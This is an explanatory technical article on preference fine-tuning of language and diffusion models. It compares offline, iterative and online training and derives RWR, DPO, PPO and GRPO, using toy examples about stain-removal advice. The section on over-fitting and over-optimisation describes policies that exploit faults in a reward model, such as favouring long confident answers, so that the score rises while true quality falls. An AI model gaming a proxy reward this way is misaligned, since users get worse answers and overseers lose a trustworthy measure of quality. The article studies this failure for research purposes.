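# Offline preference fine-tuning and iterative online reinforcement learning: performance on new prompts and over-optimisation

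## What separates offline, iterative and online preference training?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of language, image and video models. Developers start from a model that already produces fluent text or plausible pictures, collect judgements of which outputs are better, and adjust the model to make the better kind more probable. Offline training uses a fixed collection of judged outputs, while in iterative or online training the model keeps producing outputs, which are scored as training goes on. Offline training is simpler and cheaper, so Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) asked in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* whether online training is necessary. Much of the answer depends on how a model performs on prompts that did not appear in training.

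### The parts and the shared goal

A prompt is the request given to a model, such as "I spilled red wine on a wool jumper. What now?", and the response is whatever the model produces for it. With an image or video model, the prompt is usually a caption and the response is a picture or a clip. A language model has many possible responses to the same prompt because it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, as *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains. The policy is the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

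A policy might produce two responses to a question about removing a stain from a wool jumper. One advises blotting the stain and rinsing it in cold water, and the other advises pouring boiling water through it, which would shrink the wool. A judge marks the first as better, and the two responses together with that judgment form a preference pair. Developers can use many such pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that scores any response, with higher scores for responses the judges would like. Most work assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that links the difference between two scores to the chance that a judge prefers one response. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a chance of about 73% for the higher-scoring response. The trained reward model can then score advice about the jumper that no judge has read.

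The last part is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before preference fine-tuning. In the training loop Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning*, the policy answers a prompt and the reward model scores the answer. The reference model then computes how probable that answer was before this training, which is used to measure how far the policy has drifted.

Offline and online methods mostly aim at the same thing. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as

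$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\, y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the collection $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is a response from the policy $\pi_\theta$, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The score of the response is $r(x,y)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and responses. The second term is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, averaged over the policy's own responses. It is zero if the policy is the same as the reference model, and it grows as the policy concentrates on responses the reference model rarely gives. $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalised.

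A toy example shows the effect of $\beta$. Suppose the blotting advice and the boiling advice are the only two possible responses, with scores of 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each half the time. Its expected reward is then 0.5. A policy that recommends blotting 90% of the time has an expected reward of 0.9 and a KL divergence of about 0.37. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty is under 0.04, far less than the 0.4 gain in reward. With $\beta$ at 2, the penalty is about 0.74, which outweighs the gain, and the optimal policy recommends blotting only about 62% of the time.

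Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalising a policy that moves far from the reference model. The reward model is accurate only for the sort of responses it was trained on, and a policy far from the reference model produces other sorts. The penalty also keeps some variety in the responses. Without it, the policy might collapse onto one high-scoring answer.

Four methods recur in the comparisons. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) trains the policy to imitate sampled responses, weighting each by its reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained policy still gives an implicit reward for each response, based on how far training has raised or lowered the response's probability relative to the reference model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) are policy-gradient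 methods, which score responses sampled during training and raise or lower their probability accordingly.

### One scale from offline to online

All of these methods train on responses written by a model. In offline training, the reference model or another model writes the responses before the first update, and they stay fixed while the policy changes. After a few hundred updates, the policy may have begun to recommend, for example, washing wool with enzyme detergent, which can damage it. If nobody judged a response of that kind, the data contain nothing to correct it. Coverage is how well the training data include the responses the policy may come to produce.

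The remedy is to refresh the sampling model by copying the current policy into the system that generates responses. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) use $s$ for the number of updates between refreshes. Training is offline if $s$ is infinite and fully online if $s$ is 1, because every update then uses responses from the current policy. They also tested values in between, which they call semi-online. In one set-up, they trained for 1,500 steps on 1,000 prompts that users had typed to ChatGPT, which means about 150 refreshes at $s=10$ and about 300 at $s=5$.

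Iterative training occupies the slower part of this range. It goes in rounds: sample a large batch of responses, judge them, train on the batch, then sample again with the improved policy. There is no sharp border between iterative and online training, only shorter and shorter rounds. (How short they need to be is an empirical matter.)

The scale is separate from the choice of method, although people often treat DPO as offline by definition. DPO can train on pairs from any source, so it can run at any value of $s$. PPO can correct for slightly stale responses, and in practice it stays within a few updates of the current policy. Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO only at $s=1$. Comparing offline DPO with online PPO therefore changes both the method and the position on the scale. Tang and colleagues avoided this by using a relative of DPO with the same loss function for both offline and online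 training, and changing only the source of the responses.

Papers differ on whether "online" refers to new responses or new preference judgements. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) applies the term to a dataset of responses that the current policy regenerates after every $T$ updates, for any $T$. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024), an algorithm is online if it can collect new preference judgements during training, and "iterative" means that it collects them in large batches.

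### Fresh samples and fresh labels

A training run can use fresh samples, which are new responses from the current policy, without fresh labels, which are new human judgements of those responses. This is how online training works in the most careful studies comparing it with offline training. Tang and colleagues gave both methods the same set of human comparisons. The offline method trained the policy on them directly. The online method used them to train a model of the judges' preferences, which then ranked the policy's new responses without any further human judgement.

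This makes any advantage for online training puzzling. In a video game or a robotics simulator, a learner can try something new and observe how well it works. When a policy samples a new piece of laundry advice, the only feedback is a score from the reward model, which has no information beyond the old comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) makes this point using the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which says that processing data can lose information about its source but never add any. By that argument, training through a reward model should not help, yet the paper reports that online methods robustly outperform offline ones across academic, industrial and open-source comparisons.

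Fresh labels, by contrast, add new information. The AI company Anthropic collected them early on. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) retrained their reward models and policies about once a week. Crowdworkers chatted with the new policies and picked the better of two responses at each turn, and the next week's training used those choices.

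Some methods fall between the two by replacing the human judge with a cheaper substitute. The 2024 survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* describes online AI feedback, in which a language model picks the better of two new responses at every training step. That model adds information that the original comparisons do not contain, so the information argument no longer fully applies. Lanchantin and colleagues scored chat responses with a ready-made reward model and used a program to check final mathematical answers against known solutions. Such a checker gives any new response a nearly reliable label at almost no cost, which is much safer than relying on a learned estimate of human preferences.

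The terms "offline" and "online" can mislead because studies define them differently. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compares offline, periodic and online training, which it distinguishes by when the judgements arrive. The judgements are simulated by a large reward model trained on human feedback. The periodic version collects 400 batches of 64 judgements, or 25,600, before each retraining. The offline version collects all its judgements at the start, on responses from the starting model, and fits a reward model to them. It then trains the policy on responses sampled from the current policy, which Tang and colleagues would call online training. A gain of "online over offline" therefore measures the value of fresh labels in Asghari and colleagues' study, but the value of fresh samples alone in Tang and colleagues'.

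### Over-fitting and over-optimisation

Training can fail through over-fitting or over-optimisation, which are easy to confuse. Over-fitting means that gains on the training prompts do not carry over to new prompts. Over-optimisation means that the score used in training rises while true quality falls, which can happen even on the training prompts. The invented figures below show the difference on a scale of 0 to 100. "Score" is the number that training is meant to raise, and "quality" is the rating that careful human judges would give.

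| | Training prompts: score | Training prompts: quality | New prompts: score | New prompts: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Policy A: over-fitting only | 70 | 70 | 48 | 48 |
| Policy B: over-optimisation only | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |

Policy A now gives excellent advice about wine on wool but slightly worse advice than before about ink on linen. Its score tracks the quality of its advice in both cases. Policy B's reward model overrates long, confident answers, so the policy answers every question, known or new, with a page of confident text. Its gain in score carries over fully to new questions, but its advice is worse on all of them, including the known ones.

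Each failure needs its own test. Testing on held-out prompts reveals policy A's failure, but if the same reward model scores the responses, policy B gets the best result in the table. An independent judge reveals policy B's failure, but policy A will still score well if the judge sees only training prompts. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert similarly says that over-fitting shows up as different results on the same measure with different data, whereas in over-optimisation the measure "was never quite right".

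*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses over-optimisation to mean optimising against a reward model so much that it eventually hinders the true objective. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained policies against the first model and scored them with both. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's were higher. Bai and colleagues call this overfitting. Lambert reprints the same curves as an example of over-optimisation, which fits better because the policy was exploiting faults specific to the first reward model. But the second reward model is a weak stand-in for true quality. If the crowdworkers in both halves favoured long answers, both reward models would share that bias, and a policy that exploited it would not make their scores diverge.

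The two failures can be linked. A reward model may over-fit its comparisons, which Lambert lists among the possible causes of over-optimisation in the policy. But the failures also occur separately in practice. In *Improving Dynamic Object Interactions in Text-to-Video Generation with AI Feedback* (Furuta, Zen and colleagues, 2024), RWR raised the share of acceptable videos on training prompts, while the share on held-out prompts fell below its starting point. In the same study, DPO on an automatic image-preference score called HPSv2 kept raising that score while an AI judge accepted fewer and fewer of the videos.

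### New prompts and new responses

Online training samples new responses, but usually to old prompts. The policy may generate a hundred different answers to the question about the jumper without being trained on a question about ink. Tang and colleagues used one fixed set of prompts for both the offline and online training they compared, and Lanchantin and colleagues used the same 1,000 prompts throughout their chat experiment. If online training improves performance on new prompts, it does so indirectly, by changing what the policy learns from the old ones.

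In Anthropic's weekly rounds, crowdworkers held open-ended conversations, so each week brought new prompts as well as new responses and judgements. We therefore cannot credit the improvement to any one of these alone.

The phrase "out of distribution" is ambiguous in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses it for the unfamiliar responses that a reward model has to score as the policy changes, but other authors use it for unfamiliar prompts. An unfamiliar response to a familiar prompt mainly tests the reward model and can lead to over-optimisation, while an unfamiliar prompt tests whether the policy has learned something that generalises.

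New prompts also vary in how much they differ from the training prompts. Furuta and colleagues took five kinds of object movement, such as things falling or cloth being twisted, and for each kind trained on 24 prompts and tested on 8 others. Held-out prompts of this sort resemble those in the training set. A change of domain is a harder test. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained models on preferences about summaries of informal Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. They also went from engineering questions to cookery questions and, in a test of safety, from cybercrime to physical violence. A policy can pass the milder test and fail the harder one, so a claim that it generalises means little unless the kind of test is known.

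The usual summary figure is the generalisation gap, which is the score on training-type prompts minus the score on new ones. This gap can exist before any preference training. In the summarisation test of Karouzos and colleagues, the score is the percentage of cases in which an AI judge prefers the model's summary to a human-written one. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, scored 45% on Reddit posts and 16% on news, a gap of 29 points. On the engineering and cookery questions, the same model had a gap of minus 7 because it did better on cookery. A method can also shrink its gap by doing worse on the training domain, so it is more informative to compare the score on the new domain with the same model's score there before training.

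## How do reward-weighted regression and direct preference optimisation work?

RWR needs a score for every response, while DPO needs only pairs with a winner and a loser. Both follow from the same objective, expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Furuta and colleagues derive both methods and conclude that neither is better in principle. Their derivation depends on the policy that would maximise the objective if a policy could take any form.

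### The ideal policy

For a prompt $x$, that policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The formula multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Dividing by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products, makes the probabilities add up to one.

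To see why no other policy does better, take logarithms of both sides and rearrange, which gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Putting this expression in place of the reward makes the reference model cancel out of the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big]$$

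$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions, so the objective reaches its maximum when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

Furuta and colleagues derive the same formula using probability theory. They add a yes-or-no variable for whether a video is optimal, and assume that the probability of "yes" is proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$. With the reference model as the prior, Bayes' rule gives the distribution of videos given that they are optimal, which is the ideal policy.

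Suppose that a model has only three possible replies to the question about wine on a wool jumper, and that $\beta$ is 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Product | Ideal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour boiling water through it | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Take it to a dry cleaner | 0.3 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Blot it and rinse in cold water | 0.2 | 2 | 7.39 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

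The products add up to a $Z$ of about 2.79. The ideal policy raises the expected reward from 0.7 to 1.35 at a KL divergence of 0.32, so its value on the objective is 1.03. A policy that always recommended blotting would have a reward of 2 but a divergence of 1.61, so its value would be 0.39, which is lower than the reference model's 0.7.

Nobody can fill in such a table for a real model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ responses of just 100 tokens. RWR and DPO both train a network towards $\pi^*$ without computing that sum.

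### RWR as weighted imitation

RWR treats the ideal policy as something to copy. The mismatch between the ideal policy and the network is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta]$, and the only part of it that depends on the network is the average of $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over responses from $\pi^*$. Reducing the mismatch therefore means raising the probability of those responses, as in ordinary imitation learning. Nobody can sample from $\pi^*$ directly, but anyone with the reference model can sample from that and reweight:

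$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RWR}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

In the example, the weights are about 0.36 for each boiling sample, 0.97 for each dry cleaner sample and 2.65 for each blotting sample, compared with 1 for a normal training example. Boiling makes up half the samples and blotting a fifth. The policy that best fits the weighted samples is exactly the ideal one.

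Furuta and colleagues present this as a version of expectation–maximisation, a standard procedure that alternates between two steps. The first step computes the ideal policy relative to the current model. The second finds the network parameters whose policy comes closest to that ideal.

The KL divergence in this projection has its arguments in the opposite order from the one in the rewritten objective. The order matters only if the network cannot represent the ideal policy $\pi^*$ exactly. In that case, RWR produces a policy that gives some probability to every response the ideal policy might give, even if that means also giving some bad responses. Maximising the objective directly produces a policy that avoids responses the ideal policy rarely gives.

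### From the exact weight to the practical one

Four simplifications separate the exact loss from the one that Furuta and colleagues used on their video model.

Reward-weighted regression drops the normalising constant $Z(x)$ because nobody can compute it. For any one prompt, this only rescales the loss, but it changes the balance between prompts. Suppose a reply with reward $r$ gets a weight of $e^r$, and two questions each have three replies with the same reference probabilities. The rewards are 0, 1 and 2 for the first question and 2, 3 and 4 for the second. The ideal policy has the same three shares for both questions, but without $Z(x)$ every weight for the second is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as large. A network shares its parameters across prompts, so the second question has far more influence on the result.

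The method is also offline, because it takes all its samples from the pre-trained model rather than sampling again from an improved one.

In the next simplification, Furuta and colleagues change the target by replacing $\exp(r/\beta)$ with the reward $r$ itself. The products for boiling, the dry cleaner and blotting are then 0, 0.3 and 0.4, which gives a policy of 0, 0.43 and 0.57 instead of the ideal policy's 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Its expected reward is higher, at 1.57, but its KL divergence is more than twice as large, at 0.75. It therefore scores 0.82 on the objective, below the ideal policy's 1.03. No positive $\beta$ would make this policy ideal, because an exponential factor never reduces a response's probability to zero.

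The loss also no longer contains $\beta$, and the zero point of the reward scale now controls how close the target stays to the reference model. With exponential weights, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the target, because $Z(x)$ cancels it. With raw weights, adding 1 to each reward changes the target to about 0.29, 0.35 and 0.35. Adding 10 changes it to 0.47, 0.31 and 0.22, almost back to the reference model. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) add such a constant in *DPOK* when they fine-tune an image model. It keeps the weights positive and amounts to an extra imitation term, in which the policy copies the pre-trained model's samples regardless of score. They liken adjusting the constant to adjusting the temperature in RWR, which corresponds to $\beta$ here. For rewards from automatic metrics, Furuta and colleagues tried a range of scaling factors and constants and reported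 the best results.

The last simplification concerns diffusion models, the usual kind of image and video generator. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, and many different paths can end in the same picture. Computing the picture's probability would mean adding up all of them. Training uses a substitute: add noise to a finished picture and measure how badly the network predicts what was added. The squared error of that prediction gives an approximate bound on the negative log-probability, so the practical loss is

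$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\|^2\,\big]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the added noise and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction. A language model does not need this substitute, since the product of its token probabilities is exact. In Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers conclude that RWR on a diffusion model lacks a theoretical justification and optimises the reward only very approximately.

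Not everyone makes all four changes. Black and colleagues use exponential weights, and also test binary weights that keep only the samples above a reward threshold. *Diffusion Controller* (2026) contrasts the raw weights in a 2023 method by Lee and colleagues with the exponential weights in later work by Uehara and colleagues. The name RWR therefore covers methods with different targets. Furuta and colleagues claim that RWR and DPO are equal, which is true of the exact forms but not of the raw-reward version they trained.

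### An iterated method, used once

RWR comes from robotics. In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) taught simulated robot arms which motor commands would move the hand along a desired path with little effort. The arm's state corresponds to the prompt, and the motor command to the response. Their policies were normal distributions around a predicted command, so fitting them to the reward-weighted samples was a weighted least-squares regression, which gives the method its name.

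Peters and Schaal's algorithm runs in a loop. At step $k$ the arm acts under the current policy, with random noise added to its commands so that it tries new ones. The algorithm weights each command according to its reward, and the regression then produces policy $k+1$, which issues the next commands. An arm with three joints trained for about two hours of real time, and one with seven joints for about six. Peters and Schaal began with data from random movements and describe a variant for learning offline, but only to prepare the initial policy, and all later training used fresh samples.

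Offline RWR is therefore one round of an iterative method. Black and colleagues describe the method of Lee and colleagues as one iteration of RWR, and they classify RWR as online reinforcement learning when it uses several rounds of sampling and training.

If the weights are exact and each fit is perfect, every further round multiplies the probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ again, so $k$ rounds lead to the same policy as one round with $\beta$ divided by $k$. In the example, the share of blotting is 0.53 after one round, 0.80 after two and 0.93 after three. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round, but not its total distance from the original model.

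A single offline round with $\beta$ at one third has the same target in theory, but it can use only the reference model's samples. The fifth of those samples that recommend blotting would carry 93% of the total weight. A good response that the reference model gives once in 10,000 attempts will probably be missing from the samples, and reweighting cannot add it. With repeated sampling, a response that becomes more probable in one round appears more often in the samples for the next.

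### DPO as an inversion

DPO uses the same ideal policy but reads the formula in the other direction. The rearrangement in the proof expresses the reward through a policy. Replacing $\pi^*$ there with the network's own policy gives the reward function for which that policy would be ideal:

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term is the implicit reward. The second still contains the impossible sum, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between two rewards matters, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a prediction of human judgements that depends only on quantities a computer can calculate, and Rafailov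 and colleagues fit it to the preference pairs by maximum likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

For a diffusion model, prediction errors again stand in for log-probabilities, so a video's implicit reward depends on how much lower the trained model's error on it is than the reference model's.

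The inversion works in the jumper example. The ideal policy changes the log-probabilities of boiling, the dry cleaner and blotting by −1.03, −0.03 and +0.97. These changes are one point apart, like the rewards, and adding $\log Z$ (1.03) recovers the rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With those rewards, judges would prefer blotting to the dry cleaner 73% of the time and to boiling 88% of the time. Given a very large number of such judgements on all possible pairs, DPO would reach the ideal policy without using the rewards.

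Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, showing that the policy that minimises a loss of this type is the optimal policy for whichever reward function best fits the same pairs. The theorem applies to the global minimum, and two features of real data make that minimum less useful.

One problem is that the data may lack some pairs. Suppose they compare only blotting with the dry cleaner. The loss then depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of those two recommendations, which is about 1.8 in the ideal policy. A policy that recommends boiling water 90% of the time, blotting 6.4% and the dry cleaner 3.6% has the same ratio and therefore the same loss. Its expected reward is 0.16, far below the reference model's 0.7. The DPO loss doesn't rule out this policy, although training that starts from the reference model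 may never reach it.

The other is unanimous labels. If every judge in the data prefers blotting to the dry cleaner, rather than 73% of them, widening the gap between the two always lowers the loss, so the best fit is an infinite gap, whatever the value of $\beta$. A dataset with one judgement per pair looks unanimous on every pair. *Generalized Preference Optimization* traces the problem to DPO's logistic loss, which keeps falling as the gap grows. A related method, IPO, instead uses a squared loss, which is lowest at a finite gap.

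### Which way each update pushes

The gradients of the two losses show what each method does to a network at each step. RWR moves the parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\,w(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

where $w$ is the weight and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the change in parameters that most quickly raises the response's log-probability. With weights of zero or more, each sampled response either goes up or contributes nothing. Under raw weights, boiling accounts for half of the samples and has no effect on the update. If the rewards are 1, 2 and 3 instead, every sampled reply that recommends boiling pushes the policy towards more boiling. It loses ground only because the other replies gain more and the probabilities must add up to one. That loss is indirect. In a real model, the probability that good responses gain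 may come from almost any other response, good or bad.

DPO moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward. The minus sign in the second bracket pushes the rejected response down directly. Furuta and colleagues suspect that this push helps on new prompts.

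The factor in front is larger when the policy ranks the rejected response above the preferred one. It is 0.5 at the start of training, when all implicit rewards are zero. It falls to 0.12 when the preferred response's implicit reward is two points higher than the rejected one's, and rises to 0.88 when it is two points lower. Rafailov and colleagues report that a language model can degenerate without this factor.

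RWR with negative weights would still differ from DPO. A logarithm has no lower limit, so RWR could keep reducing its loss indefinitely by pushing the probability of a fixed, negatively weighted sample towards zero. DPO also lowers the probability of fixed samples, but the factor that scales its gradient shrinks as the gap between the two responses widens.

### The updates in PPO and GRPO

PPO and GRPO improve the expected reward directly. The gradient of the expected reward is

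$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

This is the RWR update with raw weights, except that the responses come from a different source. The first step is identical because the policy is still the same as the reference model. After that, RWR keeps fitting the original samples and settles at probabilities of 0, 0.43 and 0.57. The policy gradient uses new samples at each step and, without a KL penalty, continues until the policy always recommends blotting.

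Fresh samples also make negative coefficients safe. As long as the responses come from the current policy, subtracting the average reward from every reward leaves the expected update unchanged. The resulting coefficient, called the advantage, measures how much better a response did than expected. Training then lowers the probability of worse-than-average responses and raises the probability of better ones. A response whose probability is nearly zero stops appearing in the samples, so training stops lowering its probability.

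PPO estimates the expected result with a value model, a second network that predicts reward from a partly written response. It is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics, avoids that cost by sampling a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and comparing them with each other:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

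Suppose that in a group of four replies, two recommend boiling, one recommends the dry cleaner and one recommends blotting. The mean reward is 0.75, and the advantages are about −0.90 for each boiling reply, +0.30 for the dry cleaner and +1.51 for blotting. If the other three replies all recommend blotting, the dry cleaner's advantage is −1.73. Training therefore makes the dry-cleaner reply more likely early on and less likely later, once the policy usually gives better replies. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. Lanchantin and colleagues subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation.

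Both methods can make several updates on one batch, by which time the responses are slightly stale. They correct for this by multiplying the advantage by $\rho_t$, the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability when it was sampled, and they cap the benefit of moving too far:

$$\min\Big[\rho_t\hat A,\;\mathrm{clip}\big(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon\big)\hat A\Big]$$

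With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that the proof behind this correction relies on a separate advantage for each token, whereas GRPO uses one for the whole response, so they ran GRPO only on fresh samples.

PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward token by token, while GRPO adds it to the loss. The GRPO penalty adds $\beta(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta-1)$ to each token's gradient coefficient, which pushes up the probability of any token that has become less likely than under the reference model.

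Policy gradients also avoid the approximation that weakens RWR on diffusion models. Black and colleagues treat each noise-removal step as a separate action. Each step draws from a normal distribution with a known formula, so its probability can be computed exactly, unlike that of the finished picture.

*DeepSeekMath* writes many of these methods as a single expression, the average of a coefficient times $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over some source of responses. RWR also has this form.

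| Method | Source of responses | Coefficient | Direct downward push? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWR, exact | reference model | $\exp(r/\beta)/Z(x)$ | no |
| RWR, raw weights | reference model | $r$, zero or more | no |
| Offline DPO | fixed preference pairs | plus or minus $\beta\sigma(\cdot)$ | yes |
| Online DPO | current policy | plus or minus $\beta\sigma(\cdot)$ | yes |
| PPO | current or slightly older policy | advantage, from a value model | yes |
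| GRPO | current or slightly older policy | advantage, relative to the group | yes |

*DeepSeekMath* also reports a test that changed only the source of the responses. A model with 1.3 billion parameters was trained only on the correct ones, which is RWR with weights of 1 and 0. Sampling from the current policy made little difference early in training but was clearly better later, when the policy had moved away from its starting point.

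### Online DPO

Online DPO likewise builds its preference pairs from the current policy's responses instead of a fixed dataset. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, describes a loop in which the current policy generates several responses, a reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses are paired to train the policy with the ordinary DPO loss. The loop then repeats with new responses. This method needs a reward model, which DPO was meant to avoid, but it doesn't need a value model.

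Of the four replies about the jumper, online DPO would pair blotting with boiling and ignore the dry cleaner, whereas GRPO would use all four. The pairs change as the policy improves. At the start, about 94% of such groups contain boiling, so it is nearly always the rejected response. Under the ideal policy, only about 55% contain it, and blotting is more often paired with the dry cleaner.

For mathematics problems, Lanchantin and colleagues pair a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. If the group's answers are all correct or all incorrect, no pair exists, so the prompt is skipped. Such a prompt also provides no training signal in GRPO, because all the advantages are zero.

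Pairing the best response with the worst departs from the derivation because the labels for a given pair never vary. A reward model that scores blotting above the dry cleaner will do so every time, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model the dry cleaner would win 27% of comparisons. As a result, the ideal policy does not minimise the loss, and $\beta$ no longer determines where training ends. When Lanchantin and colleagues refresh the sampling model, they sometimes replace the reference model too. The penalty then limits drift since the last refresh instead of drift from the original model, as in iterated RWR.

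## Why do offline methods fit known prompts better than new ones?

Preference training updates the policy only on prompts in the training set. Performance on other prompts changes because all prompts share the same parameters, so some gap between known and new prompts is normal. Researchers have offered several reasons why offline training can widen this gap, or even push performance on new prompts below its starting point. The support for these reasons ranges from proofs to a guess.

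### How an update on one prompt reaches another

Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, calculated this side effect for a simplified language model. The network turns a prompt $x$ into a list of numbers $g(x)$, its embedding, and a last layer of weights turns the embedding into a score for each token. Every response is a single token, the embeddings stay fixed, and DPO trains only the last layer. The quantity to follow is the reward margin, which is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. For a new prompt $\tilde x$, the margin grows at a rate proportional to

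$$\frac{\beta^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(-r_i)\,A_i\,S_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the margin of the $i$-th of $N$ training pairs. The term $\sigma(-r_i)$ is 0.5 at the start and shrinks as the policy fits pair $i$. $A_i$ measures how closely the preference on the new prompt matches pair $i$. It is 2 if both prompts have the same winner and loser, 0 if their winners and losers have no token in common, and −2 if the winner and loser are swapped. $S_i$ is the dot product of the two prompts' embeddings, which measures how similarly the network represents them.

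Training on one prompt has only a fraction of its effect on a new prompt, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Suppose the only training prompt asks which water to use for wine on wool, and "cold" beats "hot". If embeddings have length 1, the margin of the right answer over the wrong one initially grows at a rate of $\beta^2$ on this prompt. "Cold" is also right for ink on linen, and if the similarity to that prompt is 0.8, the margin there grows at $0.8\beta^2$. "Hot" is right for burnt fat on a baking tray, so with a similarity of 0.5, the margin there changes at $-0.5\beta^2$ and the policy gets worse on that prompt.

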